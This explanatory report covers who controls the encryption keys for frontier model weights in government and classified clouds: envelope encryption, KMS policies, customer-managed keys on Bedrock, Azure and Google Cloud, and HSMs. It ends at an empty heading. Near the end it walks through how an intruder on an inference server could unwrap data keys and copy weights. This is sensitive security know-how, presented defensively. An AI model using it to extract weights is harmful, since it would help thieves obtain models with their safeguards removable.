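# Who Holds the Encryption Keys for Frontier Model Weights in Government Clouds

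## Model weights, encryption keys and the three parties to a government deployment

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. When a government agency uses such a model, it often runs in a commercial cloud company's data centers, from files supplied by the separate company that trained it. The cloud company stores those files in encrypted form. A party with the right powers over the encryption keys can therefore let the model load, stop it from loading, or make the files permanently unreadable.

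For most software, who holds the encryption keys is a matter for security staff. With AI models it has also become a political matter, because the company that trains a model and the government that uses it can come into conflict. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War (still called the Department of Defense, or DOD, in much of the press) were in litigation. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to completing its move away from Anthropic. When a developer and an agency part on bad terms, who decides what happens to the copy of the model in the agency's cloud depends in large part on who holds the keys.

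### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a copy

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. To produce an answer, the model turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic. The weights are stored on disk as large but ordinary files, and anyone who has a copy of those files and the software to run them has a copy of the model.

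Training is the expensive part of obtaining a working model. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

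A copy of a model's weights runs without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish on purpose. Websites can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them keep them, and the developer cannot make those people install a fix. Stolen weights are at least as hard to recall. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, and has no customers or reputation to lose by doing so.

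RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in 2024. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of outright theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Encrypted model weights are useless without the key, so a developer can store terabytes of them in another organization's data center and concentrate on protecting a few short keys.

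### Developer, host and agency

A government deployment has three parties. The developer trained the model and owns the weights, the host is the cloud company that runs the model, and the agency is the government body that uses it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call them the model owner, service provider and data owner. The developer wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the agency wants to keep its questions and the model's answers secret from the other two. The host wants to assure both that it cannot see the weights, the questions or the answers.

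One party can fill two of these roles. An agency that runs a model in its own data center is its own host, and Google is both developer and host when its Gemini models run in Google's cloud. A host may rent out the machines, storage and key management on which the developer builds a service, or it may run the service itself, as Amazon does with its Bedrock product.

Hosts serve agencies from separate regions, each a group of data centers run as a unit. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three kinds of region for the US government, all physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. GovCloud takes sensitive but unclassified work, the Secret regions take classified information, and the Top Secret regions take the most highly classified information. Customers can reach GovCloud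 over the internet, but the Top Secret regions are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection. Amazon opened the first Top Secret region in 2014.

Agencies use AI for both classified and unclassified work. The Anthropic workloads in Vincent's report were classified. A few days earlier, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing.

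Control of the keys depends heavily on whether a region is air-gapped. A server in an ordinary region can request decryption from a key system anywhere on the internet. A server behind an air gap can reach only systems on its own side, so a developer that wants to administer keys there needs equipment inside the region, or at least people cleared to work there.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

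Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, while encryption in transit protects data moving across a network, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also secures web pages. Both are routine. AWS has encrypted every new file in its S3 storage service by default since January 2023, and it requires TLS for any request involving a file encrypted with a key from its key service.

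Encryption in use, which protects data while a processor is working on it, is much less settled. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security most needed. Confidential computing, the hardware technique that provides this protection, came fourth in importance.

Ordinary inference (running a trained model to get answers) needs the weights unencrypted, because the processor has to multiply the input by their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands.

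A server that decrypted each weight at the moment of use and then discarded it would have to repeat the work for every token, because a model generates text one token at a time and each token takes another pass through the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the top speed of AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher, at about 13.9 gigabytes per second on one processor core. At that rate, decrypting a terabyte of weights takes 72 seconds. A hundred cores sharing the work would still need 0.7 seconds for every pass that used all the weights, which is far too slow for a busy service.

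The server decrypts the weights once, when it loads the model, and leaves them in the memory of its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the model's calculations. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that common serving software keeps the weights in large contiguous blocks that stay in place and reads them in a predictable order, because that is fastest. This also makes the weights easier to copy. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing vendor, say that the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), another customer, or a person with physical access could copy them with enough privilege on the machine. Encryption protects the weights only until the model loads, unless the server has memory that the host should be unable to read, which some newer hardware offers.

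The same limit applies well beyond AI. *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), guidance from the US agencies NSA and CISA, describes a customer who encrypts all data before uploading it and keeps every key on its own premises. This protects the data from an intruder in the cloud, but it is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because most services other than storage need readable data to work.

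### How envelope encryption works

Cloud systems normally encrypt large files in two layers, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. If W is a file of weights, d the data key and k the wrapping key, the host stores two things side by side:

C = Encrypt(d, W)

E = Encrypt(k, d)

Neither is any use to a person who lacks both d and k. The wrapping key stays in a key management service (KMS), a system that creates, stores and uses keys and enforces rules on who may use them. The procedure that AWS's *Generate data keys* sets out for its own KMS goes as follows when the developer encrypts a file:

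1. The developer's software asks the KMS for a data key.
2. The KMS generates one and returns it in two forms, plaintext and wrapped.
3. The software encrypts the file with the plaintext data key, erases that key from memory, and stores the wrapped one with the file.

Loading the model reverses this:

1. The server fetches the encrypted file and sends its wrapped data key to the KMS. This is the unwrap request.
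2. The KMS checks whether its rules let this caller use the wrapping key. If they do, it unwraps the data key and sends back the plaintext.
3. The server, which now has the plaintext data key in its memory, decrypts the file and should then erase the key.

The KMS never receives the weights. It can log each request, but it does not store or track the data keys it gives out. An intruder who copies a data key from the server's memory during the last step can therefore decrypt any copy of that file later without another request to the KMS. In a common variant, the host's storage service decrypts the file and sends it to the server over TLS. The plaintext data key is then briefly in the storage service's memory and never reaches the server.

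The wrapping key can itself be encrypted under another key, and so on. But as AWS points out in its description of the method, one key at the top must remain in plaintext somewhere, or nobody could decrypt anything. Arguments over who holds the keys are mostly about this top-level key.

A model with 1 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. It would fit on one server like the test machine Asad and Grunseid used, which had eight Nvidia B200 accelerators with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 gigabytes in total. If the developer splits the weights into 256 files of about 3.9 gigabytes, gives each file its own data key, and encrypts all the data keys with a single wrapping key, each server makes 256 unwrap requests to load the model, and ten servers make 2,560. The servers then don't need the KMS again until they next load the model.

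At 256 bits each, the 256 data keys total 8 kilobytes. With two layers of keys, the developer can change the wrapping key by rewrapping those 8 kilobytes, without re-encrypting the terabyte of weights. RAND counts the size of frontier weights as a defense, since a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice and stop. That defense doesn't protect the keys, so an intruder who already has the encrypted files needs to get only another 8 kilobytes out of the network.

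The count of 256 assumes one request per file. S3 calls the KMS each time somebody requests an encrypted file, so software that fetches a file in several pieces causes several calls. An optional setting reduces the number of calls by having S3 reuse an intermediate key for a limited period, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* adds that requests which use the intermediate key are not checked against the wrapping key's rules. An engineer who turns the setting on to save money therefore also loosens the control of whoever writes those rules.

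### Four powers over one key

Holding a wrapping key in a KMS covers at least four powers, which can belong to different parties.

Possession means having the key material, the secret number itself, in one's own equipment. When the AWS service generates the key, the customer does not possess it, because AWS keeps the number inside tamper-resistant hardware and never lets it out unencrypted. A customer who generates the number and imports a copy, or who keeps it in a key store outside AWS, does possess it. Either way, the customer can set the rules by writing the policy that states who may do what with the key. Use is the power to have the KMS unwrap a data key, which requires permission but not knowledge of the secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as changing the condition for decryption from "knowing the key" to having authorization under the policy. After destruction, NSA and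 CISA warn, nobody can decrypt the data the key protected, although many hosts hold a deleted key in a pending state for a while, during which the customer may be able to recover it.

A contract could divide control of the wrapping key so that four parties each have a reasonable claim to hold it. The host stores the key in its hardware, and the developer writes the policy for its use. The agency runs the inference servers, and the policy allows only those servers to make unwrap requests. An outside custodian has a login that can only schedule the key's deletion.

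If the developer and the agency have a dispute, the developer can remove the agency's servers from the policy so that their next unwrap request fails. The agency cannot reverse that, but any server that has already loaded the model still has the weights in memory. The custodian can make the files in that region unreadable to everyone, but this doesn't affect the developer's own copy elsewhere. The host can turn the machines off but cannot extract the key from its hardware.

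The four powers are not equally important. Whoever sets the rules can usually acquire the power to use the key and the power to destroy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account and can then decrypt the weights after a single edit to the policy. The developer in the imaginary contract could likewise edit the policy to let itself delete the key, so the custodian's exclusive power to do so lasts only as long as the developer leaves the policy alone. The power to use the key is also dangerous because a party that can unwrap all 256 data keys even once may come away with a complete copy of the weights, and neither changing the policy nor destroying the key afterward will get that copy back.

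## Customer-managed keys and what they cover in a hosted model

Cloud companies offer the four powers in a few standard combinations. By default, the host encrypts files with a provider-owned key, which it alone creates and manages. AWS calls this an AWS owned key. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, customers cannot view, manage or use the key, or audit its use, but they don't have to set it up or pay for it.

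A customer-managed key also stays in the host's KMS, on the host's equipment, but the customer sets its rules. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) for sandboxes*, the customer can audit the key's use, rotate it (replace the secret number with a new one), and disable or destroy it to make the data unreadable.

The customer generates an imported key on its own premises and copies it into the host's KMS, an arrangement usually called bring your own key. Both the customer and the host then have the key. NSA and CISA point out that the host may restrict the types of key it accepts.

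| Kind of key | Who possesses it | Who sets the rules | Who can use it | Who can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Customer-managed | Host | Customer | Anyone the rules allow | Customer |
| Imported | Customer and host | Customer | Anyone the rules allow | Customer |

In all three cases, the host's own software does the decrypting, so the service works only while the host has permission to use the key. A customer who imports a key keeps a copy and knows for certain where the key came from, but the host still has a copy too.

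NSA and CISA place these choices on a range. At one end, the host manages everything, and the customer typically has no say over key length or the encryption algorithm. At the other, the customer encrypts everything before uploading it. Customer-managed keys, imported keys, and key systems that run outside the host's cloud are in the middle. The agencies don't recommend one option for everybody, but tell customers to weigh how sensitive the data is, how much they trust the host, and whether they have the staff to manage keys themselves. They also warn that a customer can expect only limited assurance when the host controls all the cryptographic equipment.

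CISA (2024) released this guidance in March 2024 with four companion sheets on cloud security. It is marked version 1.0, which appears to be the latest.

### Who counts as the customer

In a host's documentation, the customer is whoever has the account. If a developer rents servers and storage from AWS and builds its own model service on them, the developer is the customer, and a customer-managed key over the weight files is the developer's key. If an agency pays AWS for access to a model that AWS runs, the agency is the customer, but the weights are not among its files. A salesperson could therefore truthfully tell the agency that "the customer controls the encryption keys" even though the agency has no control over the keys to the model.

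AWS's *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs* gives a general division of responsibility for models on Bedrock, Amazon's managed AI service. The customer controls its application and the data the application uses, while the model's developer controls the pre-trained model and its training data. AWS doesn't specify how this division applies to encryption keys.

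AWS's *Data encryption* is more specific, since it lists what a Bedrock customer can encrypt with a key from the KMS. The list includes:

- models that the customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples
- the training and validation data for that work
- agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks
- document collections that a model can search
- jobs that evaluate a model's performance

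The developer's base model, the version that every customer starts from, is not on the list.

Customer-managed keys could also cover customers' conversations. For two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS by default keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS stores this material itself and doesn't share it with Anthropic. It plans to offer a program that lets eligible customers encrypt the stored traffic with keys they manage. An agency that joined would gain control over up to a month of its own questions and answers, which may well be the most sensitive data it has on the service, but not over the weights.

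NSA and CISA's general guidance suggests that this is normal. In software as a service, where the customer uses a finished application that the host runs, they say the host controls all encryption keys, though the customer may still have to secure its own stored data. An agency that sends questions to a hosted model is in much the same position.

The customer may not know which company runs the KMS. NSA and CISA note that one cloud company sometimes uses another's KMS, and they advise customers to ask how the two divide the work. That advice applies to some AI products for government. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes an application of the same name that runs in a dedicated environment on a platform owned by Palantir, a software and data company. An agency tracing the keys would have to ask both companies.

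### Where Bedrock keeps the developer's model

An AWS account is a container for computers, files and keys, with its own logins and permissions. On Bedrock, AWS runs each model developer's models from a separate model deployment account. The developer cannot enter that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because it keeps their prompts and the model's answers away from the developer.

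In older AWS wording, quoted by a user on the AWS re:Post forum, each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account." Bedrock's inference account had permission to call the models, but the escrow accounts had no permission to reach Bedrock's other accounts. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* adds that the base model and any fine-tuned version are in separate S3 storage buckets.

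None of this identifies the wrapping key for the base weights. A file and its key can be in different accounts. When a customer supplies a key for a fine-tuned Bedrock model, for example, the files go into storage that AWS controls, while the key stays in the customer's account. A developer's lack of access to the deployment account therefore means only that its staff cannot log in and change things there.

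### How Bedrock uses an agency's key

Bedrock gets access to a customer's key through a grant, a permission attached to one key that allows a named party to perform listed operations with it. If an agency fine-tunes a model and wants its own key to protect the result, the process runs as follows:

1. The agency creates a key in its own account and writes the policy for it. The policy names which of the agency's logins may fine-tune the model and which may only query it. AWS recommends adding a condition that the KMS accept only requests that come through Bedrock.
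2. The agency starts the fine-tuning job and specifies the key. Bedrock asks the KMS to create a primary grant, which lets Bedrock check the key, generate data keys, decrypt them and create further grants. The primary grant lasts until the agency deletes the model.
3. Bedrock creates a secondary grant for the job in hand. It allows the same operations except creating more grants.
4. Under that grant, Bedrock obtains data keys and encrypts the new model's files with them. It saves the files in a bucket that AWS controls. When the job ends, Bedrock retires the secondary grant automatically.
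5. When someone at the agency uses the model, Bedrock checks that person's login as well. It keeps a piece of encrypted text beside the model and tests whether the login has permission to decrypt it.

The last step means that Bedrock's permission is separate from the user's. An agency can let a team query its model but not make another one by allowing the team's login only to decrypt. Copying a model may take two policies, one that allows decrypting the original and one that allows encrypting the copy.

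Bedrock creates a new secondary grant for each later operation of this kind, such as copying the model or reserving computing capacity for it. The agency can see this activity in its logs, which it could not do with an AWS owned key. AWS's example log entry for a primary grant records the time, the key, the login that started the job, and the four operations that Bedrock may perform.

The agency can revoke the grant or change the policy at any time, and AWS says Bedrock will then be unable to access the fine-tuned model. That leaves open what happens to a copy already in a server's memory. The base model is unaffected, so the agency can still use it like any other customer.

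An agency's customer-managed key may protect much of the developer's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* describes a fine-tuned model as a private copy made for the customer. If that copy contains a full set of weights, most of what the agency's key encrypts came from the developer. If Bedrock saves only the changes from the base model, the key covers much less. In both cases AWS controls the bucket that holds the files, so the agency can stop Bedrock from decrypting the model but cannot download the files and decrypt them itself.

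Bedrock encrypts imported models differently. Customers can import open models they have customized, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's models, as well as Amazon Nova models they have customized in another AWS product. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* explains that a customer-managed key adds a second layer of encryption over the one AWS applies with its own key. Bedrock has to remove both layers to read the files. Either the customer or AWS can therefore block access, but neither key alone is enough to decrypt the model.

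An agency that imports an open model controls a key to a complete set of weights. But anyone can download the original from the developer, so the key protects only the agency's changes. An agency can't import a closed model such as Claude, whose weights are the ones worth stealing.

### The equivalents on Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure cloud environment, where they don't interact with any service that OpenAI operates. Microsoft has also said there are "no runtime connections to the model providers." OpenAI doesn't have access to a customer's prompts or answers.

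Microsoft encrypts the data that customers store with the service, such as uploaded training files and saved conversations, and customers can add their own key. Microsoft-managed keys remain underneath as a baseline, much like the two layers on a model imported into Bedrock. Some preview features don't support customer keys. Fine-tuned models belong exclusively to the customer that made them, and Microsoft says they are encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing," which fits the general limit on encryption at rest. Microsoft's account of data handling covers prompts, answers, stored data and fine-tuned models, but not the keys to OpenAI's base weights.

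Google Cloud offers AI models through its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. A customer that uploads its own model there can protect the files with a customer-managed key, both in storage and in the copies Google uses to deploy the model. Google Cloud's *CMEK* excludes data in memory from this protection, though Google automatically takes the model out of service if the customer disables the key. For tuning, Google lists support for customer keys with two older language models, BERT and T5, and with image generation. It doesn't support customer keys for tuning on TPUs, Google's own accelerators.

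The customer gives Google access by assigning a role on the key to a service account, a Google-managed login for software. The role lets the account encrypt and decrypt with the key. Bedrock's grants serve the same purpose, but AWS issues short-lived grants for particular operations under a long-lived one, while Google's instructions set up a single role that lasts until the customer removes it. Google also recommends keeping the key and the AI work in separate projects, which are containers for a customer's resources, so that different people can administer each.

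For Google's own Gemini models, customers in the US or EU multi-regions can have Google encrypt stored conversations with a customer-managed key. One Gemini interface stores this data for up to 24 hours so that users can resume interrupted sessions, and another stores it for up to seven days. If the customer disables the key, the customer loses access to the stored sessions, but Gemini keeps running. Google Cloud also organizes its table of security controls by feature, with separate entries for online prediction, batch work and cached context, as one would expect if the controls protect customers' data.

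Claude comes in two versions on Google Cloud, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the Google-managed version, governs its data handling, bills the customer and decides when to retire each model. Larbi and Nardini (2026) write in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* that Google's platform also provides the computing capacity and moves work elsewhere when a region is overloaded or fails. They mention authorization at the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, but not keys for Claude's weights. An agency would have to know which version it was buying to know which company to ask about those keys.

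| | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure | Google Cloud's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the base model | AWS | Microsoft | Google, for Gemini and Google-managed Claude |
| What a customer's key can protect | Fine-tuned and imported models, training data, other customer data | Data stored with the service | Uploaded models, training data, some stored conversations |
| Where the host's own key stays in place as well | Imported models | All stored data | Not specified |
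| Who controls the key to the base weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The hosts can also end an agency's use of a model even if the agency's key still works. Google can retire a version of Claude on its own schedule, and AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any Bedrock model if the customer breaks AWS's terms.

### Base weights in government and classified regions

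As of December 2026, no public document appears to state who controls the wrapping key for a developer's base weights in a US government or classified cloud region. When AWS announced Bedrock's arrival in the Top Secret region, in *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it told agencies that they could encrypt their data with their own keys, a statement about customer data rather than base weights. Anthropic says that Claude is available through Bedrock in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions and refers agencies to their AWS account team for details of classified use.

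The closest thing to an answer comes from Poolside, a smaller developer, which lists customer-managed keys as the protection for data at rest in an older type of deployment that used Bedrock for inference. Poolside has since replaced that setup, and its description is weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has the same arrangement in a classified region.

At least three arrangements are consistent with what AWS has published. AWS could encrypt the base weights with a key that it owns. It could use a key in the developer's deployment account and set the key's rules itself, because the developer has no access to that account. Or the developer could keep a key in another account and let Bedrock use it, much as an agency does for a fine-tuned model. In an air-gapped region, that other account would have to be on the same side of the gap. In a dispute, a developer with the key in its own account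 could refuse the next attempt to load the model, but if AWS owned the key, the developer would have to ask AWS to stop.

FedRAMP checks that a cloud service protects its keys in cryptographic equipment of a suitable standard, which NSA and CISA recommend looking for. A service could pass that check whether the host, the developer or the agency wrote the rules for the key, so security approval doesn't show who wrote them either. Agencies can ask FedRAMP for the fuller documentation behind an authorization, which may include the answer.

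NSA and CISA also advise customers to have their service agreements describe the host's key management policies, including any mechanism that isolates the host from customer-controlled keys. An agency could extend that clause to the base weights and require the host to name whoever can change the key's policy. In their litigation, Anthropic and the Department of War disputed the company's access to models already deployed. Even a developer with no access to a running model might still control a key that the server needs the next time it starts.

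### Delivering weights to a government machine

An agency can avoid the commercial host by running the model on a government computer. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US national laboratories under which it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025).

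The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year. By late August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) were to share it for work that included studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory's director called this the first national security use of OpenAI's reasoning models on a government computing resource of this kind.

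In the three-party scheme, the laboratory had the weights on its machine and took over the role that AWS has in Bedrock. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy, so the people with the most direct access to the weights may have been a contractor's employees. OpenAI stayed involved under an agreement that provided for a careful review of proposed uses and for OpenAI researchers with security clearances to advise on safety.

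Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned encryption or keys in these announcements. OpenAI could have delivered the weights in plaintext and relied on the security of the building and the network, or it could have encrypted them and given the laboratory the key. It could also have kept control of the key after delivery, since vendors now offer systems for this. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the developer supplies encrypted model files and a key service releases the key only after the host's hardware and software pass a cryptographic check.

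On a managed service, the agency never receives the weights and depends on the host to keep serving the model. At Los Alamos, the weights were on government systems. If the laboratory could decrypt them without outside help, OpenAI had no technical means of withdrawing o3 from Venado and would have had to rely on its agreement. If the model needed a key controlled by OpenAI each time it loaded, OpenAI could have stopped it from loading at the next restart.

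## Hardware security modules

A developer that keeps its wrapping key in another company's data center needs some assurance that the company's staff can't copy the key. Cloud companies offer this through hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys internally and normally don't release them. An HSM protects the wrapping key well, but it gives much less protection to the weights that the key ultimately secures.

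### How an HSM generates, stores and uses a key

An HSM makes a wrapping key from random numbers generated inside the device, so nobody has to see the key or type it in. The key can also be stored outside the device. According to AWS's *Key stores*, the AWS service encrypts each new key under other keys it manages internally and stores several encrypted copies on systems designed for durability. The key appears in plaintext only inside an HSM.

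When a server sends an unwrap request, the HSM decrypts the data key internally and returns it, but keeps the wrapping key. NSA and CISA note that some cloud services store only wrapping keys in HSMs, while others store all customer keys there.

Tamper resistance protects the wrapping key from someone with physical access to the HSM, such as a technician who opens the case or a thief who takes the device from its rack. Some devices erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. NSA and CISA describe extracting keys as extremely difficult unless the owner has configured them as exportable. A developer relying on an HSM should check that setting as well as the hardware.

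### What FIPS 140-3 validation certifies

US agencies judge HSMs by FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that performs encryption). An accredited laboratory tests the module, then a joint US and Canadian program, run on the US side by the standards institute NIST, reviews the results and issues a certificate with an overall security level from 1 to 4.

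808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an article on a technical blog, explains that a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers only one module at one firmware version in one configuration. To be certified, the module must implement approved algorithms correctly, test itself when it starts and be able to erase its keys. At levels 2 to 4, the hardware must also resist or respond to physical tampering. The laboratory doesn't examine the software that calls the module, the access rules around it or the people who administer it. The test therefore doesn't cover the policy that sets who may unwrap a data key for model weights.

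A module can be FIPS 140-3 validated without being hardware. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the Go Cryptographic Module as a level 1 software library, with physical security marked as not applicable. The entry also carries a caveat that there is no assurance of minimum security for keys loaded from outside. A customer who imports a wrapping key into a module with that caveat is responsible for the key's quality.

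Validation also stops applying if a customer runs the HSM with FIPS mode turned off. The 808bits article cites a sales engineer at an HSM vendor who said that more than 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs do this. This is one secondhand figure, but an agency can easily ask its host which mode it uses.

All certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to the Historical List on September 22, 2026, under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. NIST tells agencies not to include modules with historical certificates in new systems, but agencies may still buy them for existing ones. Historical status is less severe than revocation, after which a supplier can't use the certificate to show compliance at all. The modules did not become weaker when their status changed, since NIST describes few major technical differences between FIPS 140-2 and its successor,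 FIPS 140-3.

Replacements are slow to arrive. In July 2026 FedRAMP counted 285 modules under active review for FIPS 140-3 and another 234 in laboratory testing. While they wait, FedRAMP lets cloud companies either switch early to a module still in the queue or keep the historical one, but they must track either decision as a risk. A FedRAMP-authorized service may therefore run on an HSM without a current certificate.

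### Shared, partitioned and dedicated HSMs

NSA and CISA divide cloud HSMs into three kinds. In one kind, the shared HSM, the host's software keeps customers' keys apart. An attacker who found a flaw in that software could sign up as an ordinary customer and use it to reach another customer's data. AWS's standard key store is of this kind, since one fleet of devices serves all customers.

A partitioned HSM gives each customer a separate section with its own administrators, access rules and data. The customers still share a physical device, so one of them might read another's keys through a side channel, an unintended leak such as a difference in timing. NSA and CISA recommend turning off features that let customers run their own code on the device. A dedicated HSM has only one customer, which removes the risk from other customers, but that customer must do all the administration.

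| | Shared | Partitioned | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AWS's standard key store | Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM | AWS CloudHSM |
| Who administers it | Host | Host runs the device; customer administers its partition | Customer |
| Who has physical access | Host | Host | Host |
| What another tenant could reach | Other customers' data, through a flaw in the host's software | Keys in another partition, through a side channel | Nothing on the device |

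The term "single-tenant" can be misleading. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a dedicated cluster of partitions, each cryptographically isolated from the other partitions on the same HSM. Microsoft also calls Azure Managed HSM single-tenant but says that different customers' instances share the underlying hardware. Both are what NSA and CISA call partitioned HSMs.

The host always has physical access to an HSM in its cloud, even when the customer owns it. Google offers to house HSMs that customers supply, but it installs them in space it controls (Google, 2024). A developer that wants to keep the host's technicians away from the HSM has to put it outside the host's cloud.

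AWS argues that most customers gain nothing from a dedicated HSM. It rates all its key stores as equally secure and recommends a dedicated HSM only when a regulation explicitly requires one. NSA and CISA say a dedicated device removes the risk from other tenants, but warn that a customer without enough staff may manage it badly. The extra isolation could be worthwhile for a key to frontier weights, since a well-funded attacker might become a tenant to get at the key.

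AWS commits to 99.999 percent availability for keys in its standard key store, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no such commitment for keys in a customer's CloudHSM cluster. It also warns against using the cluster for high-volume work with its S3 storage service. A developer with hundreds of weight files and many servers starting at once would need to test whether the cluster could keep up. AWS can see little of the cluster's configuration and logs, so it may be unable to help when something goes wrong.

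### Administrator quorums and the backup secret

A customer can administer a host-owned HSM by holding a secret required to make important changes to it. To prevent one employee from misusing that secret, the customer can divide the authority among several people and require a minimum number, called a quorum, to agree.

In Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, each administrator has a private control key, created outside Google's cloud. A customer with five administrators might require three approvals. A change then goes through the following steps:

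1. An administrator proposes it. The proposal expires after 24 hours.
2. At least three administrators sign a challenge with their control keys, and one of them uploads the signatures.
3. If the signatures are valid, an administrator carries out the change.

Google recommends keeping the control keys on physical tokens and dividing the permissions to propose, approve and execute among at least two people. If a quorum requires three of five tokens, the customer can lose two and still have a quorum, but if it loses three, Google says it can't help.

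The quorum can disable the HSM, which cuts off Google's access and makes every key in it unavailable until the quorum enables it again. The quorum can also delete the HSM, which permanently destroys the keys. The HSM turns itself off unless the quorum refreshes it at least every 120 days. If a developer's staff made up the quorum, the developer could make the keys unavailable within four months by declining to approve a refresh.

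Three people must agree before anyone can disable the HSM, but Google lets authorized staff create and use its keys without this quorum's approval. A single server with the right permission can unwrap every data key for a model.

Azure Managed HSM also gives the customer a backup secret, called the security domain, that anyone rebuilding the HSM after a disaster needs. To obtain it, the customer creates at least three key pairs for RSA, a common public-key algorithm. Microsoft recommends generating them on an offline system or the customer's own HSM. The customer uploads the public key from each pair, chooses how many of the private keys recovery will require, and downloads the encrypted security domain.

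Microsoft runs the HSM, but says in *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* that it can neither decrypt the customer's keys nor recover the cluster without the security domain. A customer that loses the security domain may permanently lose access to its keys. A developer could hold the security domain for an HSM in an agency's cloud, or people from different organizations could hold the private keys.

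### Whether an HSM keeps the host out

Hosts make strong claims about these devices. AWS says that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's plaintext keys or use them without permission. Microsoft's *Control your data in the cloud by using Managed HSM* says that the company and its agents are "precluded from accessing, using, or extracting" what customers keep in its key services.

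The claim about extraction is the best supported. The hardware resists physical attack, a laboratory has tested it, and on some services only the customer holds the secret needed to recover the keys. A host administrator who can log in to ordinary servers has no obvious way to copy the wrapping key.

Preventing the host from using the key is harder, because the host usually writes the software that checks permissions. Microsoft runs that software in a separate enclave, a protected area of a processor's memory, for each customer. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, the enclave handles incoming requests and controls access to the customer's HSM partition. It communicates only with other enclaves running code signed by the same Microsoft key. This should keep out a rogue technician, but the customer still relies on Microsoft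 not to sign code that would let Microsoft in.

An HSM does not hide the weights from a host that runs the model, because the host's software is allowed to have the data keys unwrapped and then decrypts the weights outside the HSM.

The same limit applies when an intruder takes over a legitimate caller. Suppose an agency runs its own inference servers, and the key policy allows their shared login to unwrap data keys. A flaw in the serving software lets an intruder run commands on one server. Those commands run under the server's login, so the intruder can send the model's 256 wrapped data keys to the KMS and receive them in plaintext. The server also has permission to fetch the encrypted files, so the intruder can decrypt all of them. The HSM works correctly throughout, because its rules only cover which login makes a request, not who controls the server.

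NSA and CISA warn that attackers may try to gain enough permissions to pull keys directly from a cloud KMS, and advise customers to limit those permissions and monitor requests. Monitoring could work in this example because a server that loaded its model last week does not need to make another 256 unwrap requests today. But it would miss an intruder who waited for the next restart and copied the data keys from memory.

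### Codebreaking and the transfer of keys

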